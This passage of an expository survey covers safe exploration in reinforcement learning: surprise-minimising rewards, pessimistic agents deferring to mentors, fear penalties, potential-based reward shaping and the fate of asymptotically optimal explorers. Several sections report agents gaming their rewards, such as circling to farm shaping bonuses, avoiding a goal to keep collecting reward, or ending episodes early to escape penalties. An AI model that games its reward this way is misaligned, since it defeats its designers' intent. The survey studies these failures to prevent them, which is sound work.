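Roknilamouki and colleagues use a reward with two parts. The first rewards the agent for moving towards a chosen, moderate level of uncertainty and penalizes it for going beyond that level. It gives no reward for moving along that level, where the uncertainty stays constant, so the second part rewards that movement. The agent learns offline and doesn't change once deployed, so engineers can test its behaviour beforehand. The researchers tried the method only on a two-dimensional navigation task, with a map of the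 uncertainty supplied in advance. On a real robot, a wrong map could lead the agent into the region it should avoid.

### Seeking predictable states

The penalties above compare an action with a fixed set of recordings. An agent can also avoid surprise while it is learning from its own experience. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) used the reward

r = log p(s),

where p is a density model fitted to the states the agent has visited so far in the current episode. A state with probability 0.5 earns −0.69 and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.6. The policy also receives the model's parameters as input, so it can learn to accept some surprise now in order to make later states more predictable.

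Penalising unfamiliar states produces useful behaviour when the environment is disorderly by itself. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and pile up unless the player clears rows. An agent trained with this penalty learned to play almost perfectly without seeing the score, while agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied piles and played worse over time. With the same penalty, a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, whereas humanoids rewarded for novelty jumped off because falling offers a great variety of states.

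In a quiet world, an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise may learn only to stay where it is. Even in a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent didn't explore enough to find a safe room behind doors that changed position each episode. It found the room after Berseth and colleagues added a count-based novelty bonus. The bonus and the penalty for surprise don't cancel, because the bonus measures novelty over all of training and the penalty measures surprise within one episode. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the agent choose between seeking and avoiding surprise based on how much it can control the disorder around it.

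The sum of −log p(s) over an episode is, on average, at least the total entropy of the states the agent visits, so raising the reward lowers an upper bound on that entropy. Lower entropy does not guarantee safety. Agents trained with this method avoided falls and fireballs because these were unusual in the test worlds, but the reward would not discourage a harm that was steady and predictable.

### A pessimist with a mentor

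Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent to avoid catastrophes that nobody has described or experienced. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and updates them as it observes. At each step:

1. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy whose worst result among those models is best.
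3. It draws one world model and one model of its mentor, a human or a known safe policy, from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
4. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08. Under these models, a familiar plan is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and a novel plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The novel plan has the higher average, but with β = 0.95 the agent considers all three models and picks the familiar plan, because its lowest value is 0.5 and the novel plan's is 0. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and picks the novel plan.

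If the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's value is 0.8 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers to the mentor with probability 0.15. Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from exploring, so the mentor has to show it what else is possible.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, within a broad class of events that the agent's models can detect. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

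1 − (1 − β) / (c w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world model and c is a constant that depends on E.

The proof uses a world model that matches the true one until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. No observation can refute this model before E happens, so the agent's belief in it stays in fixed proportion to its belief in the true model. If β is high enough, the agent always includes this model among those it considers. Any plan that causes E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

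The result covers only the first occurrence of E, which a fear model can't prevent. Once E has happened, the agent's experience may contradict the model that predicted zero reward, so the result doesn't cover repeats.

The guarantee holds only if the agent is extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which could raise the probability of the true model. The agent also requires far too much computation except with very simple sets of models. Its performance results hold only in the long run, and the proofs assume that the true world is among its models.

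An agent with a high β can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. But the safety theorem applies to welcome events as well as harmful ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent that has never seen a disease cured will probably leave the first cure to its mentor.

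## How bonuses and penalties differ in their effect on learning

A very pessimistic agent rates new actions too low to try them, so it never finds out for itself whether they are good. An exploration bonus has the opposite effect because it makes new places attractive to the agent, which then visits them. Changing the sign of an intrinsic reward therefore changes which experiences the agent collects, and so what it can learn.

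### The value of information and the value of a place

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) compares bonuses and penalties with the choices of an ideal learner. A Markov decision process has fixed rules, but a learning agent doesn't know at first which rules apply. The paper's framework, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), includes the agent's knowledge in the state by combining the physical state s with the history h, a record of the agent's observations and rewards so far. An action can be worthwhile because of where it takes the agent or because of what the agent learns from it.

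In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per meal. There is a bush nearby. It gives 150 per meal in one world out of ten and nothing in the other nine. Moving between the plants costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. The caterpillar has three sensible plans:

- **Eat at the weed forever:** 21 / 0.05 = 420.
- **Move to the bush and stay there, whatever it finds:** −5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 150 / 0.05 = 280.
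- **Try the bush and come back if it is empty:** about 600.

Trying the bush is best, but an agent can work this out only if it expects to learn something there. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common algorithms, including Q-learning, act as if their present beliefs will never change. Such an agent would compare 420 for the weed with 280 for the bush and stay on the weed. A bonus for visiting the bush makes up for the value of learning, which the algorithm leaves out.

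They split the best achievable value V\* into two parts, where h₀ is the history at the very start:

value of information = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

value of opportunity = V\*(s, h₀)

The value of opportunity is what a place is worth to an ideal learner that has not yet learned anything. An icy cliff edge has a low value of opportunity if walking there always carries a high risk of injury. The value of information is the value that the agent's experience has since added. Watching static for hours adds no value of information, because it doesn't help the agent collect more reward.

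Lidayan and colleagues then sort intrinsic rewards and other shaping terms by the kind of value they signal:

| | No signal about opportunity | Warns of low opportunity | Points to high opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewards information** | Visit counts, prediction error, information gain, random variety of actions, skill discovery | Empowerment, information capture | Optimism bonuses, completing a subtask for the first time |
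| **No signal about information** | – | Surprise minimisation, information cost, penalties for bending a robot's joints too far | Closeness to a goal, reaching a subgoal, keeping the ball |

Most of the bonuses for novelty and surprise belong in the top left of the table. Intrinsic fear is not in the table, but it fits best beside surprise minimisation, because it lowers the apparent value of a state and does not reward the agent for learning about it. The fit is imperfect because the value of opportunity depends only on what the agent could expect before it learned anything, whereas a fear model learns from accidents. Strictly, what the agent learns from an accident is information with a negative value.

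The table has no row for penalising information, and the caterpillar example shows why. If the caterpillar could learn which world it was in without leaving the weed, its value would rise from 600 to 2,845 if the bush had food and fall to 420 if it did not. The probability-weighted average is about 662, so information gained this way helps an ideal learner on average, even though bad news lowers its expectations. A penalty makes sense only because of what might happen to the agent while it gathers the information.

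A bonus or penalty misleads the agent when it tracks the wrong thing. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that is penalised for anything unpredictable, and so avoids Times Square because of its changing adverts, even if the streets there are safe. They suggest penalising only surprises that could cause accidents, such as the movements of other vehicles. A count-based bonus has a similar fault if a television has endless new channels, because every channel counts as a new state and none is useful.

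### How long each signal should last

An exploration bonus rewards an agent for gaining new information, so it should shrink as the agent learns. Lidayan and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 levers, only one of which gave an extrinsic reward. They gave one DQN a bonus based on how many different levers it had tried so far. The agent tried more levers than it would have without the bonus, and still learned to pull the rewarding one every time, because it eventually had few new levers left to try. Another agent received a bonus for the variety of its last ten pulls. That bonus never ran out, so the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others. This gave it more total reward than always pulling the rewarding lever would have, but less extrinsic reward.

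A fear penalty has to last, because an agent that has learned to avoid danger may later forget why. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that, without a lasting penalty, would have to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that this is undesirable. The forgetting begins when the accidents stop, so the penalty is still needed then.

A count-based bonus is largest at the start of training, when every state is new. Lipton and colleagues instead raise the fear factor gradually from zero, because they found that this made training more stable.

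*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which gradually reduces the shaping reward to zero by the end of training so that it cannot distort the final policy. This suits a curiosity bonus, but it suits a fear penalty only if the agent stops learning when the penalty is removed. In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, agents attempted fewer catastrophes once the researchers switched off learning, so a frozen policy may no longer need the penalty. An agent that keeps learning after deployment still needs its fear model.

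Both rules have exceptions. The foraging bird in Singh and colleagues' experiment needed a lifelong bonus because worms kept appearing in new places. A penalty should end when the danger does, for example after engineers repair a weak bridge. But if a penalty is made hard to forget, the agent may keep applying it despite good evidence that the bridge is now safe.

### Errors that correct themselves and errors that do not

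Rezaeifar and colleagues describe learning by trial and error as self-correcting, because an agent that overrates an action takes it and learns that it is worse than expected. This process doesn't correct the agent's estimates of actions it underrates, because it has no reason to take them.

Suppose an agent travels between two places every day. A route it knows well is worth 0.5, and a new route is truly worth 0.8. The fear model wrongly subtracts 0.5 from the new route, so it looks worth 0.3. The agent takes the known route and loses 0.3 on every trip. Because it never takes the new route, it never gathers the experience that would expose the mistake, and the absence of accidents there is not evidence of whether the route is safe.

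Suppose instead that the new route is worth 0.3, which is 0.2 less than the known one, and a bonus of 0.5/√n makes it look worth 0.8 on the first visit. By the seventh visit the bonus has shrunk to 0.19 and the route looks worth 0.49, so the agent returns to the known one, having lost 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 in reward. An agent that avoids a better route out of false fear loses 0.3 per trip, which adds up to more than 1.4 within five trips and 300 after a thousand.

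Whether experience corrects an error depends on whether the error makes a place look better or worse than it is. A bonus that is too small can keep the agent from exploring a good place, and so can a false fear. A fear model that misses a danger gets corrected when the agent has an accident. Some overestimates persist however often the agent visits, such as a prediction-error bonus for watching a noisy TV.

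#### The hot stove effect

People make the same kind of error. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses the "hot stove effect", which Denrell and James March described in 2001. Someone who touches a hot stove once may then keep away from cold ones too. People tend to avoid things that turned out badly, so they seldom discover that a bad first impression was wrong. They return to things that turned out well, and soon find out if they were too optimistic.

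A learner can come to underestimate a payoff without avoiding it completely. In Denrell's example, a learner samples a payoff with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After two samples, the learner takes ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. Ten new samples dilute an early average of 1 to about 0.17, while one new sample shrinks an early average of −1 only to about −0.67. Across learners, the final average is −0.14, and 58.7% of them end up below zero, although each one only averages the payoffs it has seen.

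Noisier payoffs make the bias larger. With a standard deviation of 5, the final average is −0.71. Using Bayes' rule to weigh all the evidence doesn't entirely remove the problem. Denrell simulated learners who did this in a version where the true averages vary around zero. Their beliefs were correct on average, but 53.4% of them still ended up with a belief below zero. The rest had taken larger samples and held positive beliefs that were further from zero.

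Denrell reports good experimental support for the effect in individuals. Psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who distrusts a stranger may never deal with that person again. It can also distort online reviews, because consumers avoid products with poor ratings and so don't write reviews that might correct those ratings.

Unlucky early results can cause this effect without any penalty, so it can also occur in ordinary reinforcement learning. A fear penalty adds another source of low estimates. The bias fades as a learner collects more samples, but an agent that avoids the place altogether collects no more. The bias also disappears if the number of samples doesn't depend on the early results. A designer could therefore have the agent test every feared route a fixed number of times in a simulator, where confirming a justified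 fear does no harm.

#### When random exploration helps

An epsilon-greedy agent will sometimes test a false fear by chance. If ε is 0.1 and the agent chooses once per trip between a feared route and another route, it takes the feared one on about one trip in 20. If it can also turn back at five points along the feared route, and prefers to at each, it completes the route on only one trip in 64 million. Random actions also test fears that are correct, and then the agent has an accident.

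Visiting the feared route corrects the estimate only if the fear model learns that the visit ended safely. Otherwise, the algorithm subtracts the false penalty each time, and the estimate stays at 0.3 even if the agent always collects the full 0.8.

Lipton and colleagues describe intrinsic fear in two ways that differ on whether the fear model learns from a safe trip along a feared route. In the paper's text, the algorithm sorts an episode's states into the safe and danger buffers only when the episode ends in catastrophe, so a safe trip would teach the model nothing unless a catastrophe followed later in the same episode. In their pseudocode, the algorithm also adds states to the safe buffer during ordinary steps, so the model can learn from every safe trip.

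Even then, random visits may be too rare. Because half of each training batch comes from each buffer, a well-trained fear model's output for the new route is

share of danger buffer / (share of danger buffer + share of safe buffer).

Suppose the fear factor is 1 and the new route makes up 2% of the states in each buffer, so the output is 0.5. The agent will switch routes once the output falls below 0.3. If it takes the new route at random on 5% of its trips and has no more accidents, the route's share of the safe buffer rises towards 5%. The output then falls towards 0.02 / 0.07, or about 0.29, and the agent eventually switches. But if the new route started with 5% of each buffer, random visits would only keep its share of the safe buffer at 5%. The output would stay at 0.5, and the agent would avoid the route indefinitely.

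### Reasons to prolong or end an episode

Suppose an agent is 50 steps from a goal that ends the episode, and it receives a penalty of 0.02 per step. Walking to the goal adds up to a penalty of 1. If the agent can instead end the episode at once without a penalty, such as by jumping into a pit, jumping is the better choice unless the reward for reaching the goal is more than 1. Discounting raises this threshold. With γ = 0.99, the penalties add up to 0.79, but the goal reward is discounted to 61% of its value, so it has to be about 1.3.

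A steady bonus, unlike a steady penalty, gives an agent a reason to keep an episode going. With a bonus of 0.02 per step and γ = 0.99, collecting bonuses forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. If reaching a goal worth 1 ends the episode, an agent standing next to the goal does better by never reaching it.

The return after an episode ends is zero, so an agent can learn to end the episode early to avoid penalties or prolong it to collect bonuses. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) found the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations and a network supplies the reward. Some of these systems gave only positive rewards and worked well in tasks where the agent had to survive, but systems that gave only negative rewards could not teach it to survive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the effect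 of positive rewards survival bias and that of negative rewards termination bias.

A biased algorithm can do well on a task that suits its bias. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests for such bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always ends the episode early does well when the rewards are −1 but badly when they are +1.

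*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar result for an idealised agent that knows its environment. The agent avoids actions certain to end its existence if all rewards are zero or positive, but takes such an action whenever one is available if all rewards are zero or negative. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would not affect behaviour, because it would lower every policy's return by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ).

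Bonuses that shrink with experience give the agent less and less reason to linger. The effect of a fear penalty depends largely on whether the agent can escape it. If the fear model outputs zero in safe places, the agent can stop the penalty by moving to one, but it can't if the model gives slight false alarms everywhere. With the fear factor of 0.5 that Lipton and colleagues used in their Atari games, an output of just 0.04 in every state subtracts 0.02 from the reward at each step, as in the example with the pit.

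Intrinsic fear also applies the full fear factor as a penalty for a fatal step. The penalty for jumping into the pit is then 0.5, while the penalty for the 50-step walk is still 1. The agent does better by jumping unless the reward for reaching the goal is more than 0.5. The agent that feared single images of a road had a reason to walk into it, because it could not escape the penalty and received no extra penalty for the fatal step.

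One remedy is to assign a value to the state after the episode ends. If the penalty of 0.02 continued forever after an accident, the discounted penalties would total 2 at γ = 0.99, and the agent could not escape them by jumping. The algorithm must then distinguish a fall from a success. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* warns that a learned reward for the end state can fail when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. Intrinsic fear already requires a way to recognise catastrophes, so it is better suited to this remedy.

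### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a simple example of how a bonus can change the best policy. A bicycle gets a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for each step. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so riding back and forth gains 1 per round trip, without limit. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

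The bicycle stops gaining from detours if the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back. A round trip then reduces the total reward by 2, as it did without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this correction in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

#### The proof

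Consider an agent that moves from s₀ to s_N in N steps. Discounted like any other reward, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)].

Every potential except those of s₀ and s_N appears twice, with opposite signs. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends at s_N, the designer must set Φ(s_N) to zero. If the task never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ has fixed limits. In both cases,

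new return = old return − Φ(s₀),

whatever the agent did. The same holds from any state s, so the value of each action changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from every action leaves their order unchanged, so the best policy stays the best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an added reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, but does not have the potential form, it changes the best policy in some tasks. A designer who knows nothing about the task can therefore rely only on the potential form to keep the best policy unchanged.

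According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. Steps within a loop can still have a positive shaping reward. The guarantee is only that no policy can raise its total return by going round the loop, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

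#### Bonuses that depend on history

A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so a potential based only on the present state can't express it. Lidayan and colleagues replace the state with the whole history:

added reward = γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ).

The terms cancel as before, so only −Φ(h₀) remains over the agent's entire life, and it is the same for every learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues proved that this form never changes which algorithm is best, and that no other form guarantees this in every task.

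That theorem concerns an agent's whole life, but an ordinary agent chooses a policy to maximise its return in the next episode. Over an episode of N steps, the added terms sum to γᴺΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where h is the history at the start of the episode and h′ is the history at the end. The agent can change this sum through what it learns during the episode. Lidayan and colleagues therefore require a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. For any ε > 0, such a potential eventually has less than ε left to rise, and from then on a policy that maximises the new reward comes within ε of the best return on the original task. The proof assumes that episodes have equal length, or that the agent receives the remaining shaping reward when an episode ends early.

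A test of the idea used Mountain Car, a task in which a car must get out of a valley. A direct reward for distance from the bottom helped the car climb higher early on, but the car later avoided the goal to collect more of this reward. Using the current distance as a potential prevented that but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost the reward whenever it rolled back. The best potential was the greatest distance so far, slightly smoothed. It doesn't fall when the car rolls back, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

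In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed a way to put any reward function, including an existing bonus, into potential form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, other researchers showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the best policy.

Lidayan and colleagues converted a prediction-error bonus into two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar the current state is to a fixed model. The other is the best accuracy the agent's forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. In a small world with a noisy TV, the original bonus led the agent to watch the TV and collect almost no extrinsic reward when the bonus was weighted heavily. With the converted bonus, the agent found the extrinsic reward sooner than with no bonus, and kept collecting it.

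#### Fear in potential form

The number of levers an agent has tried can only go up, but danger comes and goes. A potential that never falls therefore can't describe fear, so the natural choice is a potential that depends on the present state. Setting Φ(s) = −λF(s), where F is the fear model's output and λ the fear factor, makes the added reward

λF(s) − γλF(s′).

Suppose λ is 10, γ is 0.99, and F is 1 in danger and 0 elsewhere. The agent receives:

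- −9.9 when it steps into danger;
- +0.1 for each further step in danger;
- +10 when it steps back to safety.

The discounted total of the shaping rewards, counted from the moment the agent enters danger, is exactly zero however long it stays. Ordinary intrinsic fear would subtract 10 at every step in danger and never add it back. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains this cancellation as a general feature of the potential form, which subtracts at each step the potential it added at the step before.

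An accident also cancels the earlier penalty. The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, so an agent that falls off a cliff receives +10 on the fatal step, just as it would for turning back. The fall therefore reduces the agent's total reward only through the extrinsic reward, including the loss of any it would have earned later.

Fear in this form can still help an agent learn faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). A fear potential therefore acts like low initial values for dangerous states, which may help the agent avoid some early accidents. Later experience can correct these values, as it can any initial estimate. This is useful if the extrinsic reward already penalizes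 accidents enough and the agent only needs to learn to avoid them sooner.

Putting the fear penalty in potential form is less useful if the extrinsic reward penalizes accidents too little. In the earlier example of a risky policy that earned 0.6 and a safe one that earned 0.5, ordinary intrinsic fear made the safe policy better once the fear factor exceeded 2, with a loss of extrinsic reward that Lipton and colleagues bounded. With the penalty in potential form, the risky policy remains better at any fear factor.

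A designer can add caution by withholding the refund after an accident. If the potential stays at −10 in the catastrophe state, the fatal step brings +0.1 instead of +10. The discounted total is then the same as if the designer had added a penalty of 9.9 for the accident itself, so the best policy can change.

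## Curious agents near danger, and agents with both drives

An agent can learn to avoid danger without being penalized for it. Burda and colleagues trained agents that were rewarded only for prediction error, and these agents avoided dying because death returned them to the familiar start of the game. In Breakout, losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks, which the agent can predict well, so it gets more reward by keeping the ball in play.

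Agents with random network distillation (RND), by contrast, often kept interacting with things that could kill them once they had collected every reward they could get reliably. In Montezuma's Revenge they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues, who saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, suggest that dangerous positions are hard to reach and so stay rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones. In one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the RND bonus also rose sharply when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle.

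### What makes a curious agent careful or reckless

Neither bonus measures harm. A curious agent's behaviour near a hazard depends on how much bonus it earns there and how much it loses by dying.

Suppose playing near a skull earns a reward of 0.05 per step and kills the agent after 100 steps on average, while the safe parts of the game earn 0.01 per step. After each death, the agent needs 100 steps to get back to the skull and earns nothing on the way because the ground is so familiar. A full cycle takes 200 steps and earns 5, or 0.025 per step, so the skull is the better choice. If the way back takes 1,000 steps, the agent earns the same 5 over 1,100 steps, or about 0.0045 per step, and the safe parts are better. The two choices are equal when the way back takes 400 steps. A bonus of 1 for the death itself would raise that to 500.

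The designer can change the balance by deciding where the return stops. Burda and colleagues point out that a player whose future return fell to zero at "game over" might be too cautious to try a tricky manoeuvre that could reveal a secret room. In RND, only the extrinsic return stops there. The intrinsic return continues into the next game, so dying sets back the agent's exploration only by the time it takes to replay the opening.

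This design may also explain when the agents started playing with skulls. An agent that dies loses any points it could still have collected. Once it has collected all the points it can, dying only means it has to walk back.

Counting curiosity rewards past the end of an episode suits a game that always restarts. But it would teach a robot trained in simulation to treat a fall as a short delay, when a real robot that drives off a cliff can't get back up.

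### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to a thorough explorer in a world that never restarts. Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually act as well as possible in every environment that a computer could simulate. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of this standard. An agent meets the strong version if, with probability 1,

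best possible value from here − value of the agent's policy from here → 0.

The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time tends to zero. Both versions measure the gap from wherever the agent is now, so, like Strehl and Littman's guarantee, they don't count the harm of having fallen into a pit.

The theorem's only assumption about the true environment is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would have at least a fixed chance of causing it.

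If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. The word would be odd for a chess program, but a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would have lost a great deal of ordinary ability. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a pen gives a psychiatric patient a means of self-destruction.

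The proof shows that such an agent must try everything. For a plan that consists of a single action, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a certain situation keeps recurring, but the agent takes the action there only five times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the true one until the sixth attempt and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so it can't tell the worlds apart and behaves the same in both.
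4. In the second world, the best possible value is the maximum every time the situation recurs, but the agent's own value stays below it. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

The same argument works for any number of attempts, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans by induction. The agent therefore tries every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has at least probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 10,000 attempts, that bound is about 1 in 22,000.

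An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump from a great height to find out whether it could fly. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

### Replies to the theorem

The theorem does not apply to agents that lack the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. One such agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable worlds and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while an uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is an even chance that the date never comes. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. At the start, trying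 the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action. If the uncertain action still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it ever will has dropped to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the safe action from then on.

Cohen started a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the title *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. Wei Dai asked why the conclusion wasn't simply to prefer agents like AIXI. Cohen answered that almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of initial beliefs, so knowing that an agent is optimal in this sense doesn't help much in predicting how much it will explore. He added that the agent would still have to trade learning against safety, and that a human "parent" could steer it towards situations where the tradeoff is less severe.

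Another reader objected that real agents know a lot before they start, so they don't need to explore so exhaustively or allow for the laws of physics changing tomorrow. Cohen accepted that we can be fairly sure about physics, but argued that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must still either go without some knowledge or risk destruction.

Rohin Shah agreed that an agent can't explore without any violations without guidance from someone who already knows how to avoid them. But he thought an agent with a good enough model could explore safely by looking for places where it is unsure about the reward but sure that no lasting harm will follow. A person who tries a new food, for example, doesn't know whether it will taste good but is quite confident that it won't be fatal.

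The theorem rules out the attractive-sounding goal of an agent that is sure to find the best policy in any environment. It doesn't predict what will happen to an RND agent or one with a visit-count bonus, because simple exploration methods are asymptotically optimal only in much narrower classes of environment. It also doesn't predict when the disaster will happen.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest agent called Mentee. The more information it expects to gain from handing control to a mentor, the more likely it is to do so. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it hands over control less and less often and eventually does at least as well as its mentor. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over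 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on 6.7% of steps and earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it can still end up in a disaster while acting on its own beliefs.

### Adding a bonus and a penalty

The most direct way to give an agent both drives is to put both terms in the reward:

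total reward = extrinsic reward + exploration bonus − penalty.

Suppose a new and dangerous state gives no extrinsic reward, a bonus of 0.6/√n on the nth visit, and a constant penalty of 0.4. The net reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on the first visit, about 0.42 − 0.4 = 0.02 on the second, and about 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05 on the third. The bonus and penalty are equal at n = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so the penalty is larger from the third visit onward. If each visit carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the risk over the first two visits is 19%.

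The number of visits grows with the square of the ratio of bonus to penalty. Doubling the bonus to 1.2/√n makes it exceed the penalty on the first eight visits. Each state has its own visit count, so with the original bonus, an agent that finds 1,000 dangerous states has a reason to visit each of them twice.

Safe places delay this because their bonus has no penalty to offset it. A first look at the danger earns 0.2. A safe place with the same bonus earns more than that until its ninth visit, so an agent with enough safe places to explore will go to them first. By the tenth visit to each, a safe place earns only 0.19, and the agent turns to the danger. A second look at the danger earns 0.024, so it becomes attractive only after about 600 visits to each safe place.

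A penalty above 0.6 would make the net reward negative even on the first visit, though the agent might still cross the dangerous state to reach unexplored places beyond it. The penalty also has to apply from the start. A fear model trained without examples of this kind of accident may rate the state as safe, leaving the agent with only the bonus.

RND's separate value estimates could help with some of this. The agent could keep a third estimate for penalties, which would let it look hundreds of steps ahead for novelty but only a few steps ahead for danger. But it would still add the estimates together, so a large enough novelty bonus would outweigh the penalty.

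### Too much caution too early

A very large penalty creates the opposite problem, an agent that hardly explores. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a DQN to cross a small island on a grid, where stepping into the water ended the episode with a penalty. The agent fell in a few times early on and learned to assign low values to every state, including the safe ones. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit, and seldom reached the goal.

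A second DQN received its distance from the nearest water as an additional input. It learned low values for cells beside the water and high values for cells further away, explored much more of the island, and found the best policy. Both agents received the same penalty, so the first one struggled because it couldn't tell where the penalty applied.

Mani and colleagues then had agents learn this information for themselves. A network estimates the probability that an unsafe state lies one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, up to a fixed horizon. The network resembles a fear model, but the policy receives its estimates as an extra observation, and the reward doesn't change. On four tasks, including driving in traffic and turning a pen with a robot hand, existing algorithms learned faster and were safer during training when the network was added. In the pen task, two of the standard methods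 each recorded more than 6,600 failures without it. Agents with the network still have accidents early in training.

Risk aversion can trap an agent in the same way. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a lower cost, but a guard occasionally appears there and pushes the cost far above the limit. The long route has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that considered only average cost took the short route. A risk-averse agent should have taken the long one, but it took neither when the guard was rare enough. Apparently, it overestimated the cost of a route it had hardly explored.

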